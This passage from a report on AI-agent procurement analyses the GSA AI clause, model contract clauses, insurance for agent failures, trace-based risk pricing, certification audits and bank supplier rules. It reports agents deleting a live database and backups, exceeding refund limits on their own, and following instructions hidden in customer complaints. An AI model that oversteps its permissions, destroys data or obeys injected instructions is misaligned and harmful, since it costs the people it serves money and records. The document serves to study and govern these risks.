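The vendor has to pass the relevant duties on to suppliers that design, develop, deploy, run or monitor the AI, to the extent that they handle government data. A model provider that processes the permit applications on its own servers comes under these duties. The developer of an open model probably does not if the vendor downloads the model and runs it on a government-approved cloud, because the developer never sees the data. This answers much of PSC's objection, although the exception from foreign-control terms covers only fully open models and open-source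 components, not models for which only the weights are published.

The vendor remains responsible to the agency even for a model it doesn't control, so it has a reason to choose a model provider that will promise prompt notice of incidents and changes. A small vendor that can't get such promises would have to accept the risk or stay out of the federal market.

The clause takes precedence over conflicting terms of service, including those a user accepts by clicking a button or visiting a website. An agency can therefore disregard online terms that let the vendor train on customers' data. But the clause helps only where terms conflict. If the vendor's terms cap its liability at a year's fees and the government contract does not address the loss in question, there may be no conflict, and the cap could still apply.

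Federal agencies already had an advantage over private buyers on indemnities. Some AI providers ask business customers for open-ended indemnities, but a federal official generally can't give one because it could commit money that Congress hasn't appropriated. Standard federal contract terms also make such an indemnity unenforceable against the government.

### "Commercially reasonable" and "best efforts"

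Neither phrase obliges the vendor to achieve a result. American courts usually judge what is commercially reasonable by asking what a sensible company in the same business would do in the circumstances, given the cost, so the practice of other vendors matters. If every competing refund agent has a button that stops it within seconds, a vendor that offers only a support email address will struggle to defend that choice. An agency will also struggle to show that its vendor had to let customers approve individual payments if no competitor does so.

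The standard also depends on the use described in the contract, so an agency that describes its purchase only as "AI support for permit services" will find it harder to argue for payment controls later.

"Best efforts" applies to the vendor's checks on its AI suppliers. Courts disagree about whether it demands more than reasonable efforts, and many treat the two as the same. In *Bloor v Falstaff* (1979), a federal appeals court held that a brewer that had bought the Ballantine beer brand broke its promise to use its best efforts to keep sales high when it cut marketing to save money. The brewer didn't have to bankrupt itself for Ballantine, but it couldn't consider only its own profits. By the same reasoning, a vendor can't skip checks on a plug-in's developer merely to save money, but it isn't in breach just because a careful check missed something.

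Will presents "best efforts" as a step up from the June draft, which required "due diligence". The change may be smaller than it sounds, because Wiley's alert says the contractor must exercise best efforts to conduct due diligence. A contractor could read that as requiring it only to try to check its suppliers. It can show compliance with suppliers' attestations and records of its own checks, so much of the evidence will be paperwork.

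### Whether the clause requires containment

The clause restricts where the agency's data can go more than it restricts what the agent can do. An agent that copies permit applications to an unapproved website puts its vendor in breach, so the vendor has good reason to block such sites. But the same agent could delete records or pay the wrong people without any data leaving the approved cloud. Neither Legal 500 nor MeriTalk lists any duty to use a sandbox, give the agent separate credentials or limit what it can spend.

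The March draft came a little closer to covering an agent that uses credentials the agency gave it to wipe a database table, because it required reasonable safeguards against the loss and destruction of government data. MeriTalk describes the final duty as protection against unauthorised access, disclosure and use, which doesn't fit that case well. The table might not even count as government data for this purpose if nobody had ever submitted it to the model.

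An agency can fill these gaps in its own order, using clauses of the kind already described for the retailer.

| Control | Under the GSA clause | What the agency would need to add |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Limits on where government data may go | The agent's own credentials, permitted actions, spending limits and network addresses |
| Human approval | Commercially reasonable means of oversight and intervention | Which actions need approval, and whose |
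| Logs | A summary of recorded steps, with an audit trail | What the agent must record, and for how long |
| Model changes | Notice, usually 30 days ahead for a new LLM | Fresh tests before the new model can issue refunds |
| Incidents | Notice within 72 hours if government data may be at risk | Notice of harmful actions with no security failure |
| Suspension | The agency may stop using the LLM at any time | Whether fees stop too, and who handles the work |
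| Liability | Decommissioning costs, up to 25% of the order | Wrong payments and the cost of restoring data |

The government's right to test could partly make up for the lack of containment rules. The government may run automated assessments of the LLM for bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factors it chooses, which could include resistance to hidden instructions. Under the March draft, it could also keep its test questions secret, which makes it harder for a vendor to train a model to pass them. But tests of the model's answers don't show whether the finished agent can exceed a spending limit. To find out, the agency would have to test the agent with its tools and credentials connected, and the vendor wouldn't have to show that the agent stays within a limit unless the order set one.

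The clause also generally doesn't apply to agents that contractors use as internal tools if the government neither buys them nor has access to them. If an integrator's coding agent deleted the agency's records during work on the permit system, the clause probably wouldn't cover the incident, although other terms in the integrator's contract might.

### What happens when a vendor breaks the clause

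The agency's quickest remedy is to suspend the LLM, and it no longer has to cite an unresolved performance problem to do so. It can also terminate the contract for cause and recover decommissioning costs (the cost of removing the system). On a $2 million order, the 25% limit would cap the recovery at $500,000.

That limit applies only to decommissioning. If the permit agent mistakenly pays out $5 million, the agency's claim for the money depends on the rest of the contract. Under the government's standard terms for commercial products, the seller is generally not liable for consequential damages from defects in accepted products unless an express warranty provides otherwise. An agency that wants its vendor to pay for mistaken refunds should therefore ask for a warranty that covers them.

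A federal vendor can also lose future business. Under GSA's rules, staff must refer serious performance problems to an official who can bar a company from federal contracts, and failures across several contracts may justify a ban. For a vendor that depends on government sales, the threat of a ban could matter far more than the decommissioning costs.

False statements are riskier still, because under the False Claims Act a company that knowingly makes false claims for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. In March 2025 the defence contractor MORSECORP paid $4.6 million to settle allegations about its cyber security. It had given itself a score of 104 out of 110 on a required assessment, and a consultant later put the true score at −142. A vendor could face a similar case if it certified an audit trail its agent didn't have, but an honest vendor would not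 face one because its agent failed despite reasonable safeguards.

Members of the public cannot use any of these remedies themselves. A permit holder whose refund goes to someone else has to rely on whatever rights she has against the agency or under general liability law.

### European and Australian model clauses

Public buyers in the EU can attach model contractual clauses for AI to their contracts and adapt them, but they are not required to use them. A network of public purchasers supported by the European Commission published the current clauses in March 2025, building on clauses that the city of Amsterdam drafted in 2018. There is one version for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk and a lighter version for other systems.

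Under the high-risk version, the supplier promises the buyer that it will meet the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, automatic logging, human oversight and cyber security. A city therefore has its own claim if its supplier fails to meet them, in addition to any action a regulator might take. The high-risk version also covers the system's design more fully than GSA's clause does. But the model clauses leave liability and payment to the main contract, so a buyer could adopt all of them and still find the supplier's liability capped at a year's fees.

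The Act assigns high-risk status mostly by subject, such as hiring or decisions on public benefits. An agent that refunds permit fees might fall outside those subjects even though it can spend public money on its own. Its buyer would still do better to start from the high-risk version and remove what it doesn't need.

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency also publishes model clauses that buyers can adapt. Some cover sellers that supply an AI system, and others cover sellers that use AI to deliver a service, such as a consultancy that writes a report with a chatbot. The service clauses let the buyer require the seller to disclose the AI it uses and to remain responsible for the result, which addresses a gap that GSA left open. With those terms, an agency could at least ask about the integrator's coding agent before the integrator used it on the permit system.

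Either template takes effect only if a buyer chooses it and persuades the supplier to agree. A small town will have no more success than the retailer if a large AI company refuses to sign. GSA's clause requires less containment than a careful buyer could write into a template, but it applies to vendors whether or not an individual agency thinks to ask for it.

### American defence purchasing

Section 1513 of the 2026 defence authorisation act, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for the AI it buys. The framework covers the whole system, including model weights and development methods, and addresses risks such as theft, tampering, insider threats and supply chain weaknesses. The Pentagon must write the framework into its purchasing rules, and vendors have no obligations under section 1513 until it does.

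The framework mainly addresses what outsiders might do to the AI. Better protection against tampering would make an agent harder to weaponize, but it wouldn't stop an untampered agent from deleting a database if that seemed the fastest way to finish a task. An agent could meet a high standard of physical security and still have far too many permissions.

The Pentagon has also suspended part of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, its main system for checking contractors' cyber security. The phase it suspended in July would have required many defence contractors to get outside assessments from November 2026. Its purchasing offices can rely on contractors' self-assessments instead. Contractors must still meet the underlying standard for protecting sensitive information, but the MORSECORP case shows how badly a self-assessment can misstate whether they do. A framework for AI that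 relied on self-assessment would have the same weakness.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can also use its purchasing power to press a vendor to remove safeguards. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) recounts that early in 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum to allow the use of its model for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused because it wanted to keep its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

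The government's response went beyond ending one contract. In late February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and GSA announced it was removing the company from the schedule it had joined the previous August. The Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other defence contractors. Within hours of the order, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, giving the department an alternative supplier.

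GSA's March draft, which appeared about a week later, gave the government a licence to use AI for "any lawful Government purpose" and prohibited a system from refusing a request because of the vendor's own policies. If GSA had kept those terms, every AI vendor on the schedule would have faced much the same demand as Anthropic. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) report in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the June revision dropped both terms.

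The Pentagon had a serious argument. Elected officials and the courts decide what the armed forces may lawfully do, and a private company that can switch off a tool during an operation has power that voters didn't give it. On the other side, a vendor knows where its model is unreliable, and the law may not yet prohibit a use that would be reckless with present technology. The people it might harm aren't part of the negotiations, so the vendor's restrictions may be the only protection the contract gives them.

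Anthropic sued in March, and later that month a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the order and the supply-chain label, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law. Neither decision settled whether a vendor can keep its own usage limits when the government wants to buy without them. The government can ordinarily choose another supplier, and the legal dispute was about the punishment it imposed beyond that.

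The dispute makes voluntary restrictions look expensive to vendors. It also gives other buyers a reason to ask whether their version of the product has the same restrictions as the government's.

### Whether public terms reach private contracts

GSA's clause could affect the retailer's contract through the product, because a vendor that has built an audit trail and a stop control for the permit agency can offer them to every customer at little extra cost. Flow-down could spread some terms further, because a model provider that has agreed to report incidents to one vendor within three days will find it harder to tell others that this is impossible. The law firm Bradley expects other agencies to adopt similar requirements, since a White House budget office memo points them in this direction and a government-wide rule may follow. Its forecast covers only public contracts.

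Better evidence comes from the building industry. The economists Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel (2014) studied California cities that had adopted green standards for their own new buildings. Private developers in those cities also became more likely to meet the standards, and more local professionals trained in them. The purchasing rules seem to have helped create expertise that private customers could then use.

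It is easier for AI vendors than for builders to offer government customers different products and terms. OpenAI and Anthropic have made special versions of their models for government, and rules on data location give them another reason to do so. A vendor could promise federal customers notice of incidents within three days and offer a retailer no such notice, because the retailer has no rights under the government's contract. Security features are therefore more likely than contractual promises to spread from government to other customers. A buyer can improve its chances by asking for a control that the vendor already supplies to the government, since the vendor can't then claim that the control is too hard to build.

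Compliance costs weigh more heavily on companies with small federal sales. Suppose, using invented figures, that lawyers, supplier checks and audit tools for the clause cost a vendor $150,000 a year. That is 0.5% of federal sales for a company that sells $30 million a year to the government, but 25% for one that sells $600,000, and the smaller seller may leave the federal market. For this reason, PSC asked GSA for a phased start and a lighter burden. ACT, which represents mostly smaller technology companies, asked for duties that varied with the sensitivity of the data in its *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026).

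These groups represent companies that would save money under weaker terms, and none of their warnings includes a count of suppliers that have left. GSA also reduced the burden by excluding incidental uses of AI and accepting existing security reports. Still, the problem is real for the public as well as for the companies. If small vendors leave, agencies will depend more on a few large ones, which are best able to refuse a buyer's terms.

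ACT's proposal is good, but an agent's danger depends on what it can change or spend as well as on how sensitive its data is. A permit-refund agent handles fairly ordinary information but can still lose millions of dollars. Duties that grew with these powers would spare the maker of a simple document assistant much of the cost and require the strictest containment for the agents that can do the most harm.

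## Requirements set by insurers, certifiers and financial regulators

A vendor with no government customers may still face security requirements from insurers, certifiers and financial regulators. An insurer can refuse to cover an agent that has no spending limit, a certifier can withhold a certificate, and a financial regulator can penalise a bank that trusted a careless supplier. Each deals with many companies, so each could learn which safeguards work sooner than any one company could. Insurers have the most direct reason to learn this because they pay for the failures, but many are still working out which agent failures their policies cover.

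### Which policy pays for an agent's mistake

Companies buy separate policies for separate kinds of loss, and an agent's mistake can be left uncovered by all of them. After its agent sent out $400,000 in wrong refunds, the retailer would probably look first at its cyber insurance, which typically covers the costs of a break-in or ransomware attack. But most cyber policies are designed for security events such as unauthorised access, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*, and an agent that uses the access its owner gave it may not cause one. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) raises the same problem with PocketOS, whose coding agent deleted its live database and backups. Nobody had broken in, so the incident may not have triggered a cyber policy.

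Errors and omissions (E&O) insurance covers claims by clients that the policyholder's work or product was faulty. The vendor's E&O policy could pay the retailer's claim for the refunds, but only as much as the vendor owes, so if the contract caps the vendor's liability at $60,000, the cap also limits what the insurer pays on the claim. The retailer's own E&O policy would normally cover claims by its clients, not money it gave away by mistake.

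General liability insurance covers injuries to other people, damage to their property and a few other wrongs, such as defamation, but not a wrong refund. Other uses of agents involve still more policies. Insurance Insider mentions employment insurance for hiring tools and directors' insurance for failures of corporate governance, and concludes that a single AI clause for all these policies would be almost impossible to write.

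*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Leung and colleagues could assign a position to 461 of the 1,430 combinations. Of these, 52.7% were claims of cover, 19.7% were exclusions, and 27.5% were "silent", meaning the policy neither clearly covered the threat nor excluded it. They treat their count of covered threats as an upper limit because they worked from public material, including insurers' marketing.

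Silent cover worries insurers because they may owe money for a risk they never priced. More than 90% of insurers' AI exposure is in silent cover, according to a July 2026 report from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures agents. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* notes that the report's co-authors included researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Some people in the industry think such warnings are overblown and serve to sell new AI policies, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. AIUC does sell such policies, but it is still unclear what older policies cover.

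### The wording of AI exclusions

Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for American insurers, issued three optional exclusions for general liability policies, effective January 2026. The broadest, form CG 40 47, removes cover for injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. Form CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. The third form, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover for injury and property damage arising out of generative AI from policies for products and completed work.

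Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that all three forms define generative AI as a machine-based system, trained on data, that can create "content or responses". The definition includes text and code, so it covers the model inside almost any current agent. American courts also often read "arising out of" broadly, requiring only a loose causal connection. If the retailer's agent tells a customer that she can safely cover a space heater, and her house burns down, the insurer could refuse to pay even if a faulty heater contributed to the fire.

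These forms make little difference to wrong refunds, which general liability insurance never covered. Exclusions in E&O policies matter more to a vendor. The insurer W. R. Berkley has written one for E&O, directors' and fiduciary policies that applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI, according to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. A vendor whose policy has that exclusion might have no cover for its main product. Another insurer, Hamilton, has excluded claims "in any way involving" generative AI, according to Policyholder Pulse.

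It is unclear how many insurers use these exclusions. George Lewin-Smith, whose company Testudo sells separate AI cover, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt the ISO forms immediately. In July 2026 Joe Lam, who helped write the forms, said he didn't know how many insurers had adopted them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). AIG asked regulators for permission to exclude AI but said it had "no plans to implement" the exclusions immediately, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. An insurer that excludes AI may lose customers to a rival, because nearly all of them use it.

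Reuters found that cyber insurers have mostly clarified their policy wording instead. Some are discussing narrower exclusions, one for a single AI failure that hits many companies at once and another for a costly decision by an agent that worked as designed. The second exclusion would leave the retailer without cover for many of its agent's mistakes.

A blanket exclusion also doesn't reward security. It applies equally to a sandboxed agent and one with unrestricted access, so the policyholder can't regain cover by adding safeguards.

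### Policies written for agents

From 1 January 2027, the cyber insurer Cowbell will sell a policy for American businesses that use AI agents. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) reports that the policy is triggered by an "AI Incident", which can happen without an intruder. An agent can cause one by exceeding its authorised scope, acting without required approval, producing inaccurate output or failing to stay within established controls. The policy may cover the costs of investigating the incident, money the business can't recover, charges run up by an agent stuck in a loop, and some third-party claims.

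This wording gives the retailer a reason to set limits on its agent in advance. If the agent sends a $900 refund despite a rule requiring approval above $200, the retailer can cite that rule in its claim. Without such a rule, it would have to rely on another trigger, such as inaccurate output. Even then, the cover for lost money applies to manipulation, unapproved actions and control failures, and the retailer couldn't claim that a control failed if it had never set one.

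Armilla, the start-up that sells AI cover through Lloyd's, offers up to $25 million. Its policy covers agents' incorrect decisions and improper use of tools, according to Beinsure. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) reports that Armilla tests a model for weaknesses and assesses the customer's risk management before agreeing to insure, and that it avoids medical diagnosis and mental health uses. Armilla and the insurer Chaucer have agreed in advance that Chaucer's policy covers breaches and technology failures while Armilla's covers the behaviour of the AI itself, according to Reinsurance News. This makes a customer with both policies less likely to wait while the insurers argue over which of them should pay.

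The cause of the retailer's wrong refunds would still affect its chances under each kind of policy:

| Cause of the wrong refunds | Retailer's cyber policy | Vendor's E&O policy | Retailer's policy written for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster hides instructions in a complaint | Possible, if the policy treats this as unauthorised access | Possible, if the vendor owes the retailer for weak defences | Likely, as manipulation |
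| The retailer never set a refund limit | Doubtful, because nobody broke in | Unlikely, if the vendor was not at fault | Uncertain, because no control failed |
| The agent gets around a limit on its own | Doubtful, because nobody broke in | Possible, if the vendor promised that the limit would hold | Likely, as a control failure |

Cover for AI claims can also be much smaller than the policy's overall limit. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a $5 million insurance programme that pays at most $500,000 for an AI claim.

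Not all insurers that cover agents examine them closely. Testudo promised not to carry out invasive, time-consuming audits. Klaimee, a start-up that promises a decision within 24 hours, scans public data, asks 30 questions about governance and runs more than 100 test attacks. Passing 100 tests in a row would show only that an agent fails less than about 3% of the time, at the same 95% confidence as in the contract tests.

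Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, receives material from strangers and can send information out. The retailer's agent does all three when it looks up orders, reads complaints and writes emails. Leung and colleagues found no insurance policy that expressly covered or excluded this combination. They suggest that buyers try to remove one of the three abilities before seeking insurance, and that insurers consider the combination when deciding whom to insure and on what conditions.

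### How an agent's record becomes a price

An insurer must be able to measure safeguards before it can reward them. Insurers of agents have almost no claims records to work from, unlike fire insurers, who have long ones. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes using traces, step-by-step records of what an agent did. The paper prices each run of an agent separately, for a particular customer and task, because the same command can be harmless in a test system and disastrous at a bank.

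Their software first sorts each action into a class, such as reading, sending a message, making a payment or deleting. It then scores the action on how hard it is to undo, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, how late in the run it comes and how clearly the agent caused it. It multiplies the first score by a weighted sum of the other four, so an action that changes nothing adds no risk. The score for the whole run combines the average action score with the worst ones, so one deletion still affects the result even among a hundred harmless reads.

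A further formula turns the run's score into the amount that the insurer can expect to pay:

L = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

Here p is the chance of a claim, which depends on the run's score. S is the size of the loss, D is the deductible the customer pays first, and C is the policy limit. The customer also pays a share ρ of the remaining loss. The factor v lowers the result when it would be hard to show the agent caused the loss, and E is the average over possible losses.

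Suppose, using invented figures, that the retailer's agent has a 0.1% chance of losing $400,000 over a weekend. The deductible is $25,000, the policy limit is $250,000, the retailer keeps 10%, and v is 0.8. The loss exceeds the deductible by $375,000, but the policy limit caps this amount at $250,000. The expected claim is 0.001 × 0.8 × 0.9 × $250,000, or $180. With the containment clause's $5,000 daily limit, the loss would stay below the deductible and the expected claim would be zero.

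In this formula, poor logs lower v and make the cover cheaper, but only because the insurer expects to pay fewer of the customer's claims. A buyer that compares policies on price alone could easily miss this.

The premium, calculated from completed runs, is the expected claim plus a margin, plus a charge based on the average of the worst 5% of outcomes. During a new run, the agent's actions so far can trigger a review, sandboxing or a stop, but only if the expected loss prevented outweighs the disruption.

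Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 simulated runs and 1,000 real runs by coding agents, and used 31 public cases to estimate the size of losses. In the simulation, a single price for every customer of a product differed from the expected loss by an average of $17,700 a run, compared with $569 for prices based on traces. The single price overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 a run and undercharged some financial firms by as much as $55,000. Low-risk customers would then leave, raising the price for those who stayed.

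The improvement in accuracy is less impressive because the paper's own rules generated the losses that the prices had to match. In a separate check on 5,000 real coding runs, the risk score was a weak predictor. It scored a run that went badly as riskier than one that went well about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network reached 68%, but a customer would struggle to challenge the reasons behind its scores.

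Accurate premiums did not reduce the worst losses, since a premium only moves a loss to the insurer. When the score also triggered controls, the average of the worst 5% of losses in the real coding runs fell by 72%. This required reviewing 18.8% of runs, while a panel of AI models needed to review 51.3% for the same protection. However, Xu and colleagues assumed, rather than observed, how much loss a control would prevent. If reviewers approve nearly everything, as users of Claude Code do, reviews will prevent less loss than assumed.

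Accurate prices also don't protect an insurer whose customers all suffer losses at once. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a bad model update raises every customer's loss by $100,000. Losses from separate accidents average out as an insurer adds customers, but this shared risk gives the average loss per customer a standard deviation of about $10,000 (√(0.01 × 0.99) × $100,000) however many customers there are. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb one $400 million loss, but not 10,000 claims from a single AI provider's error. In the paper's simulation, a heavy charge for the worst outcomes raised the insurer's solvency rate from 4.5% to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought cover.

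Xu and colleagues limit their method to agents with a defined role, meaning a fixed kind of task, limited permissions and a history of comparable runs. A general-purpose agent can do too many things for an insurer to learn its risks from a realistic amount of data. If insurers adopted this approach, a company would have to restrict its agent's permissions before an insurer could quote a price.

Experts reviewed 300 of the paper's risk labels and accepted 295 unchanged, but their review doesn't confirm the dollar amounts, which come from public incidents rather than insurance claims. Most of the real runs were also coding tasks, while demand for insurance may be strongest in finance and health care. The paper is therefore weaker evidence for what a policy should cost than for the claim that controls matter more than pricing.

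### Whether insurers improve security

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent, and the evidence on it is mixed. *Data Breach, Privacy, and Cyber Insurance* (Talesh, 2018) found that American insurers act as "compliance managers" that steer customers towards better practices through risk management services. The security company Sophos surveyed 5,000 technology managers in 2024, and 97% of those with a policy said their organisation had improved its defences to help its insurance position. About three quarters said this had helped them qualify for cover. However, Sophos sells such defences, and the survey doesn't show that these organisations suffered fewer attacks.

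In 2023, Marsh McLennan, which owns a large insurance broker, compared customers' answers about their security with their later claims. Automated hardening of computer settings had the strongest association with fewer incidents. A second login step helped mainly when organisations used it for all their important systems. Careful companies may differ from careless ones in other ways too, but such comparisons let insurers ask for the controls that seem to work.

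Other studies suggest that insurers often didn't do this. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) examined documents that insurers had filed with American state regulators. Some insurers charged a flat rate or relied mainly on a customer's size and industry, and only the more sophisticated ones adjusted the price for particular security controls. In 2021 the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, concluded that cyber insurance had not lived up to hopes that it would improve organisations' security.

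Insurers can also lose the evidence they need to learn from cyberattacks. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed more than 60 people involved in responding to attacks and found that lawyers often told investigators not to write a full report, so that nobody could later use it in court. An insurer of AI agents would have the same problem if customers' lawyers withheld the traces of failed runs.

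These findings don't necessarily conflict. Insurers probably have most influence when a control is simple, an outsider can check it and its absence leads to many claims. A daily refund limit meets the first two conditions, while a promise to "supervise the agent appropriately" meets neither. Insurers also compete, so one that asks few questions may win customers from a stricter rival.

Insurers often rely on what applicants tell them, which can be risky for both sides. In *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (Zorz, 2026), the lawyer David Halbreich warns that statements about AI governance in an application can become warranties that an insurer uses to deny a claim. In 2022, the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, an electronics company, after a ransomware attack. Travelers said the company had claimed to use a second login step widely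 but used it only for its firewall, and the company agreed to the cancellation. Similarly, a retailer could lose its cover if it told its insurer that staff approve every refund above $200 but let its AI agent skip that step.

### What a certificate shows

An insurer or buyer that can't test an agent may accept a certificate from someone who has tested it. AIUC combines a standard called AIUC-1 with audits and insurance. According to Fortune (2025), auditors try to make agents fail, invent information, leak data or act dangerously, and the results affect the price of cover. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. It also requires outside tests of how an agent uses its tools, normally at least every three months.

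Auditors for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, check whether an organisation has a system for managing AI, with policies, named responsibilities, risk assessments and a way to correct problems. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. It covers the organisation and not the product, so the vendor could earn one without any auditor trying to trick its refund agent.

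Under either scheme, the vendor normally chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where factories had hired their own pollution auditors. The experiment instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories polluted less. The experiment made these changes together, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment.

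AIUC has a reason to want honest audits, because certifying dangerous agents would expose it to more insurance claims. But it also needs vendors to buy certificates, and a very strict standard might drive them away. A buyer could reduce this conflict of interest by choosing the auditor itself, or by asking for the raw test results as well as the certificate.

Frequent model changes are a harder problem. If a vendor passes its AIUC-1 tests in January and switches models in February, the new model could issue refunds for about two months before the next round of tests. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate remains valid after such a change, but it shows only that the vendor had a process for assessing changes. The retailer therefore needs its own right to have the new model tested before it goes live, whichever certificate the vendor has.

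A certificate also can't cover choices the buyer makes later. The auditor may have tested the agent with narrow permissions and a refund limit, while the retailer gives it access to every account and sets no refund limit. The retailer should check whether the version and settings the auditor tested match its own.

### Rules that pass through banks to vendors

Banks have less freedom than the retailer to accept a vendor's standard terms. Suppose the vendor also sells its agent to a European bank, which uses it to handle disputed card payments. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, the bank remains fully responsible for complying with the rules when it uses an outside technology supplier. DORA also requires the bank to limit system access to what approved work requires, so the bank can't lawfully give the agent more than that.

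DORA requires the bank's contract with the vendor to specify where the vendor handles data and how it protects that data, and to oblige the vendor to help with incidents and cooperate with regulators. If the agent supports a critical or important function, the contract must also include performance targets, rights to inspect and audit the vendor, and a transition period if the bank leaves. A vendor that refuses these terms can't lawfully serve the bank in that role. This gives the bank a bargaining advantage that the retailer lacks, because every other EU bank has to ask for the same terms.

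European regulators can also supervise the most important technology suppliers directly. Their first list of these suppliers, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It didn't include OpenAI or Anthropic, but a bank that uses their models through one of those clouds may still depend on a listed supplier.

New York's financial regulator takes a less prescriptive approach. Its October 2025 guidance on outside suppliers explains existing cyber security rules for banks, insurers and other licensed firms without adding new ones. The regulator tells firms to assess suppliers before hiring them, monitor them during the contract and remove their access when it ends. It also recommends contract terms on access controls, encryption, prompt notice of security incidents and the use of subcontractors. Where relevant, firms should consider a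 clause on acceptable uses of AI and on whether the supplier may train models on the firm's data. A bank can't pass its legal responsibility to a supplier, so it has good reason to ask for these terms even though the guidance is not a rule.

Britain combines contract terms with direct supervision. A Financial Conduct Authority rule requires firms to ensure that their contractors disclose developments that could materially affect the outsourced work, cooperate with the regulator and give access to relevant data and premises. Reed and colleagues report that technology suppliers responded to such duties by offering special terms for financial firms.

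Since 2025 the British Treasury has also been able to designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. A designated supplier must submit a self-assessment each year, test its response to severe scenarios and run incident exercises. In July 2026, Reed and colleagues still expected the Treasury to designate major AI providers by the end of the year. The regime is meant to prevent disruption across the financial system, so a designation wouldn't necessarily protect an individual bank from an agent's mistaken payments.

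Reed and colleagues argue that contracts for AI services could converge on an industry norm as buyers and suppliers learn what both sides can accept. Regulators could speed this up by requiring financial firms to obtain particular results from their suppliers. But Reed and colleagues expect vendors to resist such terms for agents, because nobody can reliably predict an agent's unwanted actions.

Requirements are therefore more likely to converge on audit rights, access to logs and notice of changes than on guarantees about an agent's behaviour. Reed and colleagues suggest that regulations should require an agent to perform at least as well as a person would in the same situation. A bank could also put that standard in its contract, for example by comparing the agent's error rate on disputed payments with that of its own staff. The vendor then wouldn't have to promise perfection. This would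 work less well for rare disasters, because the agent and the staff may not have caused any yet.

Regulation can also discourage the monitoring these terms depend on. Reed and colleagues point out that a firm that monitors its AI closely creates evidence of its own failures, while one that monitors little can plausibly claim it didn't know. If a bank finds bias while following one regulator's rules, the finding could show that it has broken another regulator's rules. A regulator could reduce this problem by penalising missing logs more heavily than faults a bank finds and reports itself.

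Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, warn that if regulators supervise AI providers directly, foreign governments may object and different countries' rules may overlap or conflict. They also doubt that regulators have the expertise to spot risks that spread through shared models, and suggest making the providers do more of that analysis. This would use the best available knowledge, but the providers would be assessing risks they have a commercial reason to play down.

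## What happens after an agent causes harm

When an agent causes harm, the company using it has to act before anyone knows the cause. Suppose the retailer's staff arrive on Monday and find that the agent issued $400,000 in wrong refunds. The vendor contract, the insurance policy and data protection law may all set deadlines that run out before the investigation ends.

### From discovery to claim

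The retailer would normally take these steps, though several of them overlap:

1. Stop the agent. The retailer revokes the agent's credentials, cancels any refunds still in the queue and asks its bank to recall the others.
2. Preserve the logs. Restoring a database can overwrite the traces of what the agent did, so the retailer should copy the damaged system before repairing it. It should also ask the vendor in writing to keep its own logs, which the vendor may otherwise delete on schedule.
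3. Give notice. If personal data is affected, the GDPR generally gives the retailer 72 hours from learning of the breach to tell the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Accidental loss or destruction of personal data counts as a breach, so this duty can apply even if there was no attacker. The insurer needs early notice too, and may refuse to pay for a settlement it didn't approve.
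4. Establish the cause from records of the agent's actions and settings, not from the agent's own account.
5. Identify the responsible party. The retailer has to work out who controlled the part that failed, and whether that company had promised anything about it.
6. Claim under the contract or the insurance policy. Customers must generally return money they received by mistake, so the retailer should ask for it back. The vendor will want to deduct whatever the retailer recovers, or could easily have recovered.
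7. Answer regulators. Lawyers should check these answers against the claim, because a statement that the retailer's own settings were at fault could help the vendor.

### When an agent destroys its user's data

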